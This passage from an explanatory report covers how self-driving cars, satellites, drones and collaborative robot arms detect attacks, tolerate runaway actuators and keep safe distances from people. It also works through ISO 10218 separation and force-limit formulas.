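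Tsai and colleagues tested two attacks on a physical vehicle, the QCar, a small-scale self-driving car that the company Quanser makes for research. One blinded the car's depth camera, which measures distance, and so weakened its obstacle detection and braking. The other altered the software that recognises objects.

The camera experiment tested detection only. Tsai and colleagues trained seven standard machine-learning classifiers to separate normal driving data from data recorded during blinding, using 88,976 samples split almost evenly between the two. The best classifier, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), labelled 83.8% of the samples correctly. It missed about 11% of the attack samples and, judging from its precision, raised a false alarm on about 22% of the normal ones.

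The random forest's results look much better in a further test on a single portion of the data. With a suitable threshold, it missed none of 13,902 attack samples and gave false alarms on 4% of 3,893 normal ones. But nearly four-fifths of that portion was attack data, so the averages over the whole dataset are probably a better guide. Even a 4% rate would be awkward if every alarm stopped the car, because at ten samples a second it means a false alarm about every two and a half seconds. A real system would have to wait for several alarms in a row before stopping the car, which would travel further in the meantime.

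In the software experiment, the car's computer regularly calculated a *hash* of the recognition software's important files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and compared it with a stored trusted value. If the two differed, the car switched to a backup recognition module and restored the original files. The check caught every alteration at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 metres per second. In one timed run, the car detected the tampering after 0.030 seconds and restored the files in another 0.002 seconds.

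The timing was probably favourable. Tsai and colleagues ran the checks at intervals of one, three and five seconds, and an alteration made just after one check would go unnoticed until the next. Even with checks one second apart, a full-size car moving at 10 metres per second would travel 10 metres between them, which equals its whole braking distance.

In another run, the car was travelling at 0.33 metres per second when the tampering began at 10 seconds. It drove on with the backup module rather than making an emergency stop, and halted correctly at a stop sign at 20 seconds. This is direct evidence of a safe response, but it comes from one slow run with ten seconds between the tampering and the stop. It does not show what would happen if the sign appeared before the next check.

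The car could keep driving because it had a trusted copy of the software and its cameras still worked. A software copy doesn't help when a camera is blinded. The camera's files are intact, so the hash check detects no fault, and a backup module cannot recover an image that the camera never captured. The car would need to measure the gap with another kind of sensor, or slow down until it could stop within the distance its remaining sensors cover. Tsai and colleagues include varied sensors in their proposed design, but their blinding experiment ends when the alarm is raised.

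## Losing an actuator: what the machine can still do, and which requirements it gives up

A machine with accurate sensors can still be dangerous if one of its actuators stops following commands. In 2021, a software fault unexpectedly fired the thrusters of Nauka, a Russian module docking with the International Space Station. The station tilted by up to 540 degrees over more than 45 minutes, and other thrusters fired to bring it back, according to *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Padmanabhan and Ornik, 2025).

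### An actuator that pushes the wrong way

Engineers usually prepare for actuators that go dead, jam in one position or lose some of their force. Nauka's thrusters, however, could still push but no longer followed commands. Bouvier and Ornik (2020), in *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems*, call this a loss of *control authority*. They call a target *resiliently reachable* if the remaining actuators can still bring the machine to it, whatever the lost actuator does. The commands to the remaining actuators may depend on what the lost actuator is doing now, but not on what it will do later, so every actuator needs a sensor that measures its actual output.

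Ordinary robust control may not cover this case, because it does not measure the disturbances and requires them to be much smaller than the control forces. A gust of wind against a heavy car is small enough, but a runaway thruster can push as hard as the thrusters opposing it. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2022) classifies the problem as a differential game, with the lost actuators as the opponent.

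A machine on a straight track moves at a velocity of *u* + *w* metres per second. The main motor supplies *u*, which ranges from −1 to 1, and a helper motor supplies *w*, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. With both motors under control, the top speed is 1.5. If the helper stops responding to commands, in the worst case it pushes backwards at full strength, which reduces the top forward speed to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A 6-metre journey that took 4 seconds can then take 12.

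The outcome depends on how strong the lost motor is compared with the main one:

| Strength of the lost motor | Top speed before | Guaranteed speed after | Longest journey, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 19 times |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | may never arrive |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | none | may go backwards at 0.2 |

If the two motors are equally strong, the machine may never reach its target, but it can stand still as long as the main motor immediately cancels every push from the other. If the other motor is stronger, the machine cannot even stop, which is more dangerous to anyone behind it than failing to reach the target.

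Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2021), in *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems*, turn this comparison into a general measure. ("Driftless" means that the machine stands still when all its commands are zero.) They divide the shortest time in which the intact machine can reach a target by the shortest time that the damaged one can guarantee, and take the worst result over all targets. A direct calculation involves four optimisation problems nested inside each other. For a single lost actuator they reduce it to

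*r* = (*λ* − 1)/(*λ* + 1),

where *λ* is the number of times over that the remaining actuators can match the lost one's full push along the same line. On the track, *λ* is 1/0.5 = 2 and *r* is 1/3. They also prove that the worst targets always lie along the line in which the lost actuator pushes.

Bouvier and Ornik prove that a driftless machine with *n* state variables needs at least 2*n* + 1 actuators to survive the loss of any one of them, which means three on a track, five in a plane and seven in space. This assumes a limit on the total energy of the commands. If each actuator has its own maximum instead, as motors do, four equal actuators working forwards and backwards along lines 45 degrees apart are enough in a plane. Losing one of the four makes the machine up to 5.8 times slower.

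### Why avoidance has to begin earlier

Suppose the machine has to move 1.5 metres along its track to clear the path of someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. When intact, the machine needs one second, so it can wait until the person is 1.5 metres away. With the helper motor pushing back, it needs three seconds and has to start when the person is 4.5 metres away. The safe set is therefore smaller than it was for the intact machine.

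Slow detection makes this worse. If the machine is standing still and the fault goes unnoticed for a second, the helper pushes it half a metre the wrong way. It then has to cover 2 metres at 0.5 metres per second, so it gets clear five seconds after the fault starts. The person walks 7.5 metres in that time.

Resilient reachability guarantees that the machine reaches its target but places no condition on the route, which could pass through a person. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems* (2022) extends the measure to machines that keep moving by themselves, but leaves the problem of keeping them out of dangerous places to future work.

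### A satellite with a runaway thruster

In *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators*, Bouvier, Panag and colleagues (2023) simulate a 600-kilogram satellite that circles another to inspect it. Its holding points are 80 metres from the target, and it must stay out of the dangerous area within 50 metres of the target. The satellite has five thrusters that each push in only one direction, and a computer error leaves one of them out of control.

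The satellite can lose only one particular thruster and still be sure of being able to push in every direction. Two others together can cancel that thruster's push, and another two can replace it. Losing any of the other four can leave the satellite unable to push in some direction. For two of them, this happens when the lost thruster runs at full power, because cancelling it takes all the opposing thrust the rest can supply. For the other two, it happens when the lost thruster produces no thrust, because no combination of the rest can push in its direction. Designers therefore have to allow for a runaway actuator that produces nothing as well as one that pushes the wrong way at full power.

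*Losing Control of your Network?* (Bouvier, Nandanoori and Ornik, 2023) describes what is left as the set of pushes still available after cancelling anything the lost actuator might do. On the track, that is every velocity from −0.5 to 0.5. A machine that moves even when its actuators are idle needs some push left in every direction, and small errors must not grow exponentially during that idle motion. A two-wheeled balancing robot fails the second condition. Its motors have limited force, so they cannot bring it back once it has tipped far enough.

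The satellite's controller cannot respond instantly, because the sensors and thrusters take time to react. It predicts where the satellite will be after the delay and corrects for that. These are some of the results for the one survivable loss:

| Runaway thrust | Delay | Largest position error | Fuel used by the obedient thrusters, compared with a normal mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% of full, changing gradually | 0.2 s | 1 mm | 8 times |
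| Up to 1% of full, changing gradually | 8 s | 4 mm | 9 times |
| Up to 1% of full, changing gradually | 10 s | 3.1 m | 3,100 times |
| Up to full, changing gradually | 2 s | 0.3 m | 2,300 times |
| Up to full, switching abruptly | 1 s | 0.5 m | 2,200 times |

The controller fails with little warning. With gradual thrust of up to 1%, increasing the delay from 8 to 10 seconds raises the error from millimetres to metres. At full thrust, one more second of delay in either of the last two rows makes the satellite quickly leave its planned path. Bouvier and colleagues acknowledge that the millimetre accuracy also depends on the simulation having exact values for every position and thrust.

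They conclude that the satellite would run out of fuel before finishing if the runaway thruster fired at full strength. The fuel masses behind this conclusion look far too large. The runaway thruster alone is supposed to burn 342 kilograms in seven and a half hours. To produce so little thrust from that much fuel, its exhaust would have to leave at no more than about 10 metres per second, whereas real rocket exhaust leaves at kilometres per second. The proportions in the table are more believable, since they don't depend on the exhaust speed.

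### The energy it takes to fight back

Energy can limit a damaged machine even when its actuators are strong enough. On the track, covering 1 metre in 4 seconds takes an average velocity of 0.25 metres per second. The main motor supplies *u* = 0.25 if the helper is idle and *u* = 0.75 if the helper pushes back. Control theorists usually measure energy by the square of the command, and by that measure the motor uses nine times as much energy when the helper pushes back. Holding the machine still against the helper takes *u* = 0.5, so the battery drains even when the machine isn't moving.

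Padmanabhan and Ornik (2025) define *energetic resilience* as the most extra energy the damaged system could need to reach a target in a fixed time, including the energy the runaway actuator uses. An exact value generally can't be found for nonlinear systems, so they estimate the energy by assuming that the best command is constant. In their simulated example, the upper bound is about 2,640 units, only 4% above the estimated worst case of 2,540.

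The close match shows that one formula approximates another, but it is little evidence of real energy use, because the example ignores its own input limits. Its two inputs are each capped at 1 and act for one second, so together they can use at most 2 units of energy, yet the example's figures are in the thousands. An earlier paper, *Energetic Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (Padmanabhan and Ornik, 2024), has the same problem. It simulates an underwater robot that loses one of three engines and puts the worst case at about 20 times the normal energy, but that total also exceeds what the engines could use in the ten seconds allowed. Comparing worst-case with normal energy is still useful for deciding how much fuel or battery to keep in reserve, once the designer has checked that the remaining actuators can do the job.

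### Control reconfiguration, and drones that fly without a rotor

There is little reason to counteract a runaway motor if the machine can cut its power. With the helper switched off, the machine on the track has a top speed of 1 instead of a guaranteed 0.5. Switching it off is a simple case of *control reconfiguration*, which means changing the sensors, actuators or control laws in use after a fault or attack.

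Reconfiguration follows fault detection and identification, and ideally uses a model of the damaged machine. One common design keeps the old controller and adds a block that translates its commands. Suppose the helper has jammed at −0.5 and nothing can disconnect it. If the old controller commands a velocity of 0.4, the block sends the main motor 0.9. If it commands 0.8, the main motor would need to supply 1.3, which is beyond its limit. The commanded velocity then has to be reduced, so reconfiguration often includes setting the machine an easier task.

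The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is a well-studied example. Its rotors control four things: lift, sideways tilt, forward or backward tilt, and heading (*yaw*). Two rotors turn clockwise and two anticlockwise, so their twisting effects on the body cancel.

Suppose the front rotor of a quadrotor fails completely. The rear rotor would now tip the drone over, so the simplest response is to switch it off too. The left and right rotors then each carry half the weight instead of a quarter. Both turn the same way, so the body starts to spin in the opposite direction and speeds up until air resistance balances the rotors' torque. The drone can still steer, because a difference in thrust between the two rotors tilts it, and the controller can choose the direction of the tilt by timing that difference as the body turns.

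After losing a rotor, the drone gives up control of its heading to keep control of its height and position. *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020) describes an early solution that works this way. In 2014, Mueller and D'Andrea published a method for the complete loss of one, two or even three propellers. A drone can hover on two rotors only if its four rotors can together lift at least twice its loaded weight, so keeping this option limits how much it can carry in normal operation.

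Later designs differ in whether they need to detect the failure. *Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (2022) proposes a single controller for one, two or three failed rotors. "Passive" means that the control law is fixed and needs no fault detector, so the design is robust in the sense used here. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes a system that detects the failure in flight, changes the controller and plans a new path that accounts for the failure.

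The 2025 system has flown on a real drone, through cluttered rooms and unfamiliar forests. Earlier work mostly had damaged drones follow a path fixed in advance, which doesn't let them avoid a person who steps into it. Losing yaw control also makes people and other obstacles harder to detect, because the drone spins fast, so it carries a lidar and four plates that counteract the spin.

*Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (2026) adds a proof that a drone already on its path stays there after losing a rotor. In the simulation, a rotor fails at 20 seconds while the drone is following its path at a set speed of 1.5 metres per second. The drone stays on the path, and its spin stays within bounds. However, the fault-tolerant controller takes over as soon as the rotor fails, whereas a real drone would first have to detect the failure.

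Shutting a drone down completely is a poor response to a lost actuator, because the drone will fall on whatever is underneath. If it can still steer, it can land somewhere empty, though it will be spinning when it lands.

### Relaxing requirements at a price

The engineers of these drones decided in advance that heading was the thing to give up. Chamon and co-authors' *Resilient Control* leaves such choices to an optimisation. It starts from an ordinary planning problem:

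minimise *J*(*z*) subject to *gᵢ*(*z*, *ξ*) ≤ 0 for every requirement *i*.

Here *z* is the list of planned commands and *J* is their cost function, which measures, for example, energy used and distance from the target. The disturbance *ξ* can include the loss of an actuator. Each *gᵢ* measures how far the machine breaks requirement *i*, and is zero or negative when the machine complies.

A robust planner looks for one plan that meets all the requirements with probability at least 1 − *δ*. If the possible disturbances are severe, such a plan may not exist or may be very slow. The robust formulation also leaves out what happens in the remaining fraction *δ* of cases, so a plan that misses a requirement by a centimetre counts the same as one that misses it by ten metres.

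The resilient planner can loosen each requirement by an amount *sᵢ*(*ξ*), called a *slack*, and pays a price *h* for doing so:

minimise *J*(*z*) + E[*h*(*s*)] subject to *gᵢ*(*z*, *ξ*) ≤ *sᵢ*(*ξ*) for every *i* and *ξ*,

where E is the average over all disturbances, weighted by their probability. The planner loosens requirements until a little more slack would cost as much as it saves. It therefore gives way most on the requirements that a disturbance makes hardest to meet. Chamon and co-authors show that their formulation reduces to the robust one if *h* is a flat fee, charged once when anything at all is violated.

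The simplest illustration is a shepherd who must choose where to stand before knowing where the sheep will be. The shepherd can see far enough to cover 90% of the field, and prefers to stay near home. Under the robust plan, the shepherd moves only as far from home as needed to meet the probability requirement set by *δ* = 0.2. Under the resilient plan, the shepherd goes to the middle of the field, which is farther from home but ensures that any sheep out of sight is only a short distance beyond view.

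In another example, a simulated quadrotor has to fly down a corridor that a box of unknown weight may be blocking. The robust plan reaches the goal only when the box is light. The resilient plan exceeds the thrust limit to push a medium box almost all the way, and stops short of the goal when the box is heavy. In a third example, gusts blow the quadrotor towards a wall. The resilient controller is allowed to relax both the thrust limit and the safety region. It exceeds the thrust limit to get away from the wall, then leaves the safety region on the other side. Without these violations, the quadrotor would have hit the wall.

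Breaking a rule to avoid a crash is sensible when the other side is empty. But the optimisation accounts for a person there only if somebody has included them in the requirements, and even then it can trade their safety against other requirements.

### Which requirements should stay fixed

Suppose a delivery robot should keep 1 metre away from people, but each metre closer saves it 2 seconds. The penalty for coming *s* metres too close is 4*s*² seconds. Minimising 4*s*² − 2*s* gives *s* = 0.25, so the robot passes at 75 centimetres even without a fault. Raising the penalty tenfold reduces the intrusion to 2.5 centimetres. A squared penalty never reduces it to zero, because the penalty for a small enough violation is always less than the time saved. Chamon and co-authors acknowledge that their controller may violate requirements even under mild disturbances that it could have handled without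 violating them. They treat this as a benefit, which it can be for a thrust limit.

Averaging over disturbances causes a more serious problem. A violation that occurs only in a rare event adds little to the average, so the planner allows larger violations in rarer events. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the violation, and a requirement is equally hard to meet in two events, the planner allows a violation a thousand times as large in the event that is one-thousandth as likely. This is reasonable for a late delivery, but the distance from a pedestrian most needs protecting when the brakes fail, which is also rare.

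Requirements that protect people should therefore have no slack while any command can still meet them. Hardware limits should have none either, because a slack variable cannot change what the hardware can do. Chamon and co-authors make the same point about their corridor example, where only the robust plan is practical if the hardware sets the thrust limit. The requirements that can be relaxed are speed, comfort, route, arrival time and often the machine's own survival. The inspection satellite, for example, could abandon its inspection and move away from the other satellite, which would protect the 50-metre sphere better than continuing with a runaway thruster.

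*Resilient Control* proposes a way of mixing hard and soft requirements. It adds a fixed penalty for breaking the hard ones, but leaves the resulting problem unsolved because it is not convex, which makes the best answer difficult to find. A fixed penalty is also a weak way to enforce a hard requirement, since a planner will break the requirement if doing so improves the rest of its objective by more than the penalty. It would be simpler to allow no violations of the hard requirements and penalize only violations of the soft ones. Under the paper's own assumptions that problem stays convex, but it may have no solution.

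If the fault appears when the walker is 3 metres away, the machine on the track needs three seconds to get clear but has only two. Relaxing its arrival time or comfort limits doesn't help, because the motor is already at full power. A solver given these requirements reports that nothing satisfies them, but the software still has to send the motor a command.

Designers need to decide on that response in advance. A reasonable order is to give up the task first, then comfort and the machine's own condition, and to violate the protective requirement only as a last resort, in whatever way causes the least injury. The car whose brakes weakened 20 metres from the pedestrian cannot avoid the collision, but braking fully cuts the impact energy to a quarter. If the software repeats the last valid command, which was to hold the speed, the car hits the pedestrian at the full 36 km/h.

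## A robot arm that slows or stops as a person comes near

Factories have traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences, because a fast, heavy arm can injure anyone in its path. In a *collaborative application*, a worker and the arm share part of the workspace. For example, the robot might stack boxes on a pallet while the worker closes them. The robot's controls then have to protect the worker, mostly by slowing or stopping the arm. Slowing or stopping is an easier strategy for an arm than for a car or a drone, because an arm bolted to the floor can usually stop without endangering anyone.

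### Stopping, slowing and limiting force

The simplest protection is a *protective stop*. A sensor detects that someone has come too close, the safety system halts the arm, and work resumes once the person has left. In an emergency stop, a person triggers the halt instead, usually with a button.

*Speed and separation monitoring* slows the arm before it has to stop. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) studied two working factory cells that do this with a laser scanner. The scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed while both are empty, slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed the warning field, and stops when they reach the protective field. If the protective field ended 1.5 metres from the robot and the warning field 2.5 metres,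 the robot would run at half speed when a person was 2 metres away.

*Power and force limiting* lets a moving arm touch a person but keeps the contact too weak to injure them. In hand-guided control, the worker leads the arm by hand.

A stopped arm can still be dangerous if it is holding something heavy and its joints give way. The current standard for robot makers requires the arm to hold a safe position when the power fails (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

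### How the 2025 standard absorbed the older specification

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for *integrators*, who build a robot into a working cell. The 2011 edition of Part 2 listed the methods above but gave few details. A technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added formulas and contact limits in 2016, so integrators had to work from both documents.

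ISO (2025) incorporated "most of the requirements" of the specification into the 2025 edition of Part 2. The formula for the separation distance is now in a *normative* annex, which an integrator must follow to comply with the standard. The limits on force and pressure, which cover 29 regions of the body, are in an *informative* annex, so they are formally guidance. Hartmann and colleagues found that the limits had not changed. However, the limits matter more than before because the main text refers to them and integrators now have to measure the forces and pressures of contact. Hartmann and colleagues describe the specification as fully absorbed, which goes slightly further than ISO's wording. ISO's (2016) catalogue page still lists the specification as published and due for revision.

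The new edition does not use the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can be safe for people to share space with. The same arm may be harmless with a foam pad on the end and dangerous with a blade. The load also matters. ISO notes that a small load such as a hot metal bolt can do harm, while a large one such as a box of paper tissues can't.

Safety functions such as speed monitoring can also fail unnoticed and leave people unprotected, so the 2025 edition sets minimum reliability levels for them. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the lower level applies only to robots with an arm of at most 10 kilograms, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 0.25 metres per second. The edition also adds safety functions that limit how long the arm takes to stop and how far it travels while stopping, because the separation distance depends on both.

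The standard is voluntary in the European Union, but following it can serve as evidence that a machine meets EU safety law. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) gives March 2027 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards. The United States has adopted both parts as R15.06-2025, according to van der Hoeven's *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (2025).

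### The separation distance, term by term

A robot that uses speed and separation monitoring has to be able to stop before a person reaches it. The *protective separation distance* is the smallest gap at which it still can:

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ.

This resembles the car's stopping distance, except that the person is moving too. The terms are:

- *S*ₕ = *v*ₕ(*Tᵣ* + *Tₛ*), the distance the person covers at speed *v*ₕ while the robot reacts (*Tᵣ*) and then brakes (*Tₛ*).
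- *S*ᵣ = *vᵣTᵣ*, the distance the robot covers at speed *vᵣ* before its brakes act.
- *S*ₛ, the distance the robot covers while braking. If it brakes uniformly, its average speed is half its initial speed, so this is ½*vᵣTₛ*.
- *C*, the intrusion allowance, for how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it.
- *Z*_d and *Z*ᵣ, the uncertainty about where the person is and where the robot is.

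*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (Zhang, Faris and colleagues, 2026) calculates this distance for a UR5, a medium-sized arm, placing small blocks on a table alongside a person. It assumes a human speed of 0.8 metres per second, a robot speed of 0.3 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds. The intrusion allowance is 8 centimetres and each uncertainty is 2. The last column of the table shows what happens if the reaction time grows to 0.5 seconds and the uncertainty about the person's position to 20 centimetres. These degraded values are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

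| Term | Study's values | Degraded sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 18.4 cm | 52.0 cm |
| Robot's movement during reaction | 2.4 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Robot's stopping distance | 2.3 cm | 2.3 cm |
| Intrusion allowance | 8.0 cm | 8.0 cm |
| Uncertainty about the person | 2.0 cm | 20.0 cm |
| Uncertainty about the robot | 2.0 cm | 2.0 cm |
| Total | about 0.35 m | about 0.99 m |

Zhang and colleagues used the 35-centimetre distance to assess the robot but did not program the robot to enforce it. Their controller pushes the arm away from the person's hand as if a spring connected the two. In trials lasting just over a minute, the arm spent an average of 4.6 seconds too close with the weakest spring and 0.5 seconds with the strongest. A repelling force alone therefore reduced the violations but did not prevent them.

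Even 35 centimetres is probably too short for their equipment. The camera located the hand ten times a second, so a position could be a tenth of a second old before the controller received the next one, which is longer than the assumed reaction time of 0.08 seconds. The person and the robot approach each other at up to 1.1 metres per second, so allowing for another tenth of a second adds 11 centimetres and brings the distance to 46.

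### Why slowing down only partly makes up for poor sensing

Slowing the robot when its sensing gets worse only partly offsets the extra distance it must keep from a person. If the arm with degraded sensing slows from 0.3 to 0.15 metres per second and brakes just as hard, it stops in half the time, and the required distance falls from 99 to 84 centimetres. Slowing the arm almost to a standstill reduces the distance to 70 centimetres, still twice the original. None of those 70 centimetres depends on the robot's speed, because 40 are the person's own movement during the half-second reaction time and the other 30 are the intrusion allowance and the uncertainties.

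Slowing down recovers less than half of the lost distance, so the robot also has to keep people further away or stop earlier. Either way, it has to detect that its sensing has become worse. If it keeps using the 35-centimetre limit when the reaction time has risen to half a second, the person and the arm can move 55 centimetres closer together before the brakes act, and the arm would hit the person at full speed. A designer can guard against this by time-stamping each measurement and making the robot perform a protective stop when measurements arrive too late.

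The assumed human speed matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning light curtains and similar safeguards, uses 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for arm and hand movements, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. At 1.6 metres per second, the study's distance rises from 35 to 53 centimetres and the degraded distance from 99 to 151. The standard's 2010 edition excludes running, jumping and falling, according to its summary (ISO, 2010).

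### The separation rule inside a safety filter

The separation formula can also run in reverse, to give the fastest speed at which the robot may approach a person at a given distance. Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, write it as

*v*_max = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aTᵣ*)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*)) − *aTᵣ* − *v*ₕ,

where *S* is the current distance, *a* is the robot's braking deceleration and *C* now includes all the uncertainties. They used a UR10e, a larger arm, with *v*ₕ = 1.6 metres per second, *a* = 2.5 metres per second squared, *Tᵣ* = 0.15 seconds and *C* = 0.25 metres. These values give the following limits:

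| Distance to the person | Fastest approach |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.41 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.49 m or less | stopped |

The rule assumes that the person is always walking straight at the robot, so the arm almost stops for as long as someone stands still half a metre away at the same table.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a prediction. The system measures the person's speed and acceleration, and calculates the smallest gap that would occur between the person and the robot if the robot began an emergency stop now. The barrier function *h* is that gap minus 25 centimetres. A safety filter then applies the usual barrier condition to *h*.

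They tested two versions on a UR10e. In the first, the arm can leave its planned path freely to avoid the person. In the second, it can slow down along the path and stray from it only within set limits. The baseline was an ordinary speed limit like the one above, with the arm fixed to its path. All three controllers performed the same pick-and-place task in simulation for 15,000 seconds (just over four hours), using the same recording of a person's movements.

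| | Ordinary speed limit | Filter, free path | Filter, limited path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Waypoints reached | 100% | 63% | 93% |
| Average share of planned speed | 15% | not measured | 81% |

With the ordinary limit, the robot kept halting and took about six minutes per lap. The free-path filter was the fastest, but it missed more than a third of the points the arm was supposed to reach, and its evasive movements took the arm into the operator's workspace. The limited-path filter is the most useful of the three, but it still missed 7% of the points, which could mean dropped or misplaced parts.

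The size of the gain is uncertain. If the two controllers follow the same path, one at 81% of the planned speed and the other at 15%, the faster one should complete about five times as many laps. The table shows nineteen times as many, and Parma and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The tests on the real arm show that the extra speed can reduce safety. When a person moved quickly towards the robot, the gap sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards them. The filter was already braking or reversing the arm, but the motors could not turn it around fast enough. Parma and colleagues show such moments on a graph from one test, but do not report how often they happened or how small the gap became. They suggest increasing *C* to address the problem. Their conclusion that the method mathematically guarantees safety therefore holds only if the person moves as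 predicted and the arm can brake hard enough.

The filter differs most clearly from the ordinary rule when the person stands still 49 centimetres away. The ordinary rule stops the arm. The filter predicts that the person will stay still, so it can let the arm approach at up to 0.78 metres per second and still stop 25 centimetres short. But the arm needs 0.46 seconds to stop, and a person lunging forward at 1.6 metres per second could cover 74 centimetres in that time. The ordinary rule keeps the arm still to guard against such a lunge. Much of the filter's gain in laps probably comes from giving up some of that protection.

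When no command satisfies all its constraints, the limited-path filter drops the path limits and brakes as hard as the motors allow, giving up the task before the protective requirement. If the computer does not finish its calculation within the two milliseconds available, the robot repeats its previous command. This happened in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about once every eight minutes. Repeating a command for one cycle is harmless, since an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels only 2 millimetres in that time, but if the computer froze, a separate safety system would have to stop the arm.

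The UR5 and UR10e experiments show how the controllers respond to human movement when their sensors work. Neither set of experiments included a camera that failed or gave false positions.

### Limiting force when contact is possible

A worker who takes a part from the robot's gripper cannot keep a distance from it, and someone may stumble into an arm before it has time to stop. Power and force limiting is the fallback for these cases. It can also let a robot continue slowly after losing track of where people are, provided that contact with any part of the arm, tool or load would be within the limits.

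The permissible speed comes from treating the body part as a spring. The energy of the impact compresses the spring, and the force peaks when the compression does. Keeping that peak below a limit *F*_max gives the formula that Tonola and colleagues use:

*v*_max = (*F*_max/√*k*) × √(1/*mᵣ* + 1/*m*ₕ),

where *k* is the stiffness of the body part, *m*ₕ its effective mass and *mᵣ* the effective mass of the moving robot. Take a limit of 150 newtons, a robot of 10 kilograms, and a hand of 0.6 kilograms with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. These are again illustrative values. The arm may then hit the hand at up to 0.73 metres per second, because a light hand moves away with the blow.

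If the hand is lying against a table, it cannot move away, so it behaves as if it had unlimited mass and the permissible speed drops to 0.17 metres per second. Even that may be too fast, because the formula includes only the energy of the moving arm, and the motors may keep pushing. The standard therefore separates *transient* contact, where the body part can recoil, from *quasi-static* contact, where the robot clamps it.

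Stopping may not be enough when an arm has clamped someone. If it pins a person's hand and then locks its joints, the hand stays trapped until the arm backs away or someone pushes it clear. ISO standards include requirements for moving a robot without drive power, which helps if people nearby know how to do it.

Force limits offer little protection if the tool is sharp. A force of 100 newtons spread over a pad of 10 square centimetres is a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. Through a tip of one square millimetre, the pressure is a thousand times higher. This is why the standard limits pressure as well as force. Integrators can round off edges, enlarge the contact surface and add padding, but a blade that has to cut needs a guard or enough distance from people. The 2025 edition also requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the face or head. Hartmann and colleagues conclude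 that separation monitoring or a physical barrier will often be better for jobs that need higher speeds.

### What needless stops cost

Each protective stop delays the robot's work while it brakes, waits, restarts and regains speed. Many stops happen when nobody is in danger, because the robot stops for people walking through its protective field on their way elsewhere just as it would for someone reaching towards it.

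A larger protective field allows a faster robot but catches more passers-by. With the UR10e values above, a field of 1.744 metres allows an approach speed of 1.21 metres per second, while one of 1.435 metres allows only 0.96. Bajrami and colleagues look for the best compromise by choosing the field that minimises

*cₛλ* + *cₚ*(1 − *v*/*v*_nom),

where *λ* is the rate of protective stops, *cₛ* is the time lost to each, *v*/*v*_nom is the allowed share of the robot's normal speed, and *cₚ* is the cost of running slowly. To estimate *λ*, they filmed each cell over several shifts and counted how many stops each possible field would have caused. The camera had no influence on the robot, so an error in its tracking could lead to a poor recommendation but could not disable the safety system.

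The recommendation for one cell was to reduce the field from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. Bajrami and colleagues regard the results as only indicative because they cover just two cells. They also report that the smaller field still met the separation requirement. This is essential because a record of where people usually stand is of little use in predicting when someone will approach from another direction. The record can therefore only help to choose between fields that are long enough.

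Another way to reduce stops is to move the robot's path away from the person. Tonola and colleagues developed a planner that recalculates the path up to five times a second and estimates how much the speed limit would delay each alternative. In simulations where a person worked beside the robot for 20 seconds, the arm finished a movement in about 60% less time than one that only slowed or stopped. The advantage was smaller on a real arm, which they restricted to 30% of its top speed. The speed limit still applies on the new path, so the planner saves time without weakening the person's protection.

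However, an integrator can more cheaply weaken the protection by entering a human speed of 0.8 metres per second instead of 1.6, which shortens the separation distance in the UR5 example from 53 to 35 centimetres. The robot then stops less often, and nothing seems wrong until someone approaches at a normal walking pace. Entering an optimistic reaction time has a similar effect. Integrators face commercial pressure to make such changes. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often.

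Any change to an accepted safety set-up requires a new risk assessment, which made the companies in the field study reluctant to alter theirs. In the survey, only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation. The requirement discourages people from loosening the settings, but also from correcting a field that was too small from the start. Bajrami and colleagues recommend choosing the field at the planning stage, before the design is approved. Workers who are tired of the stops can bypass the sensors, and the 2025 edition includes guidance on preventing this at stations where people load and unload parts by hand.

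## An industrial robot whose controller has been tampered with

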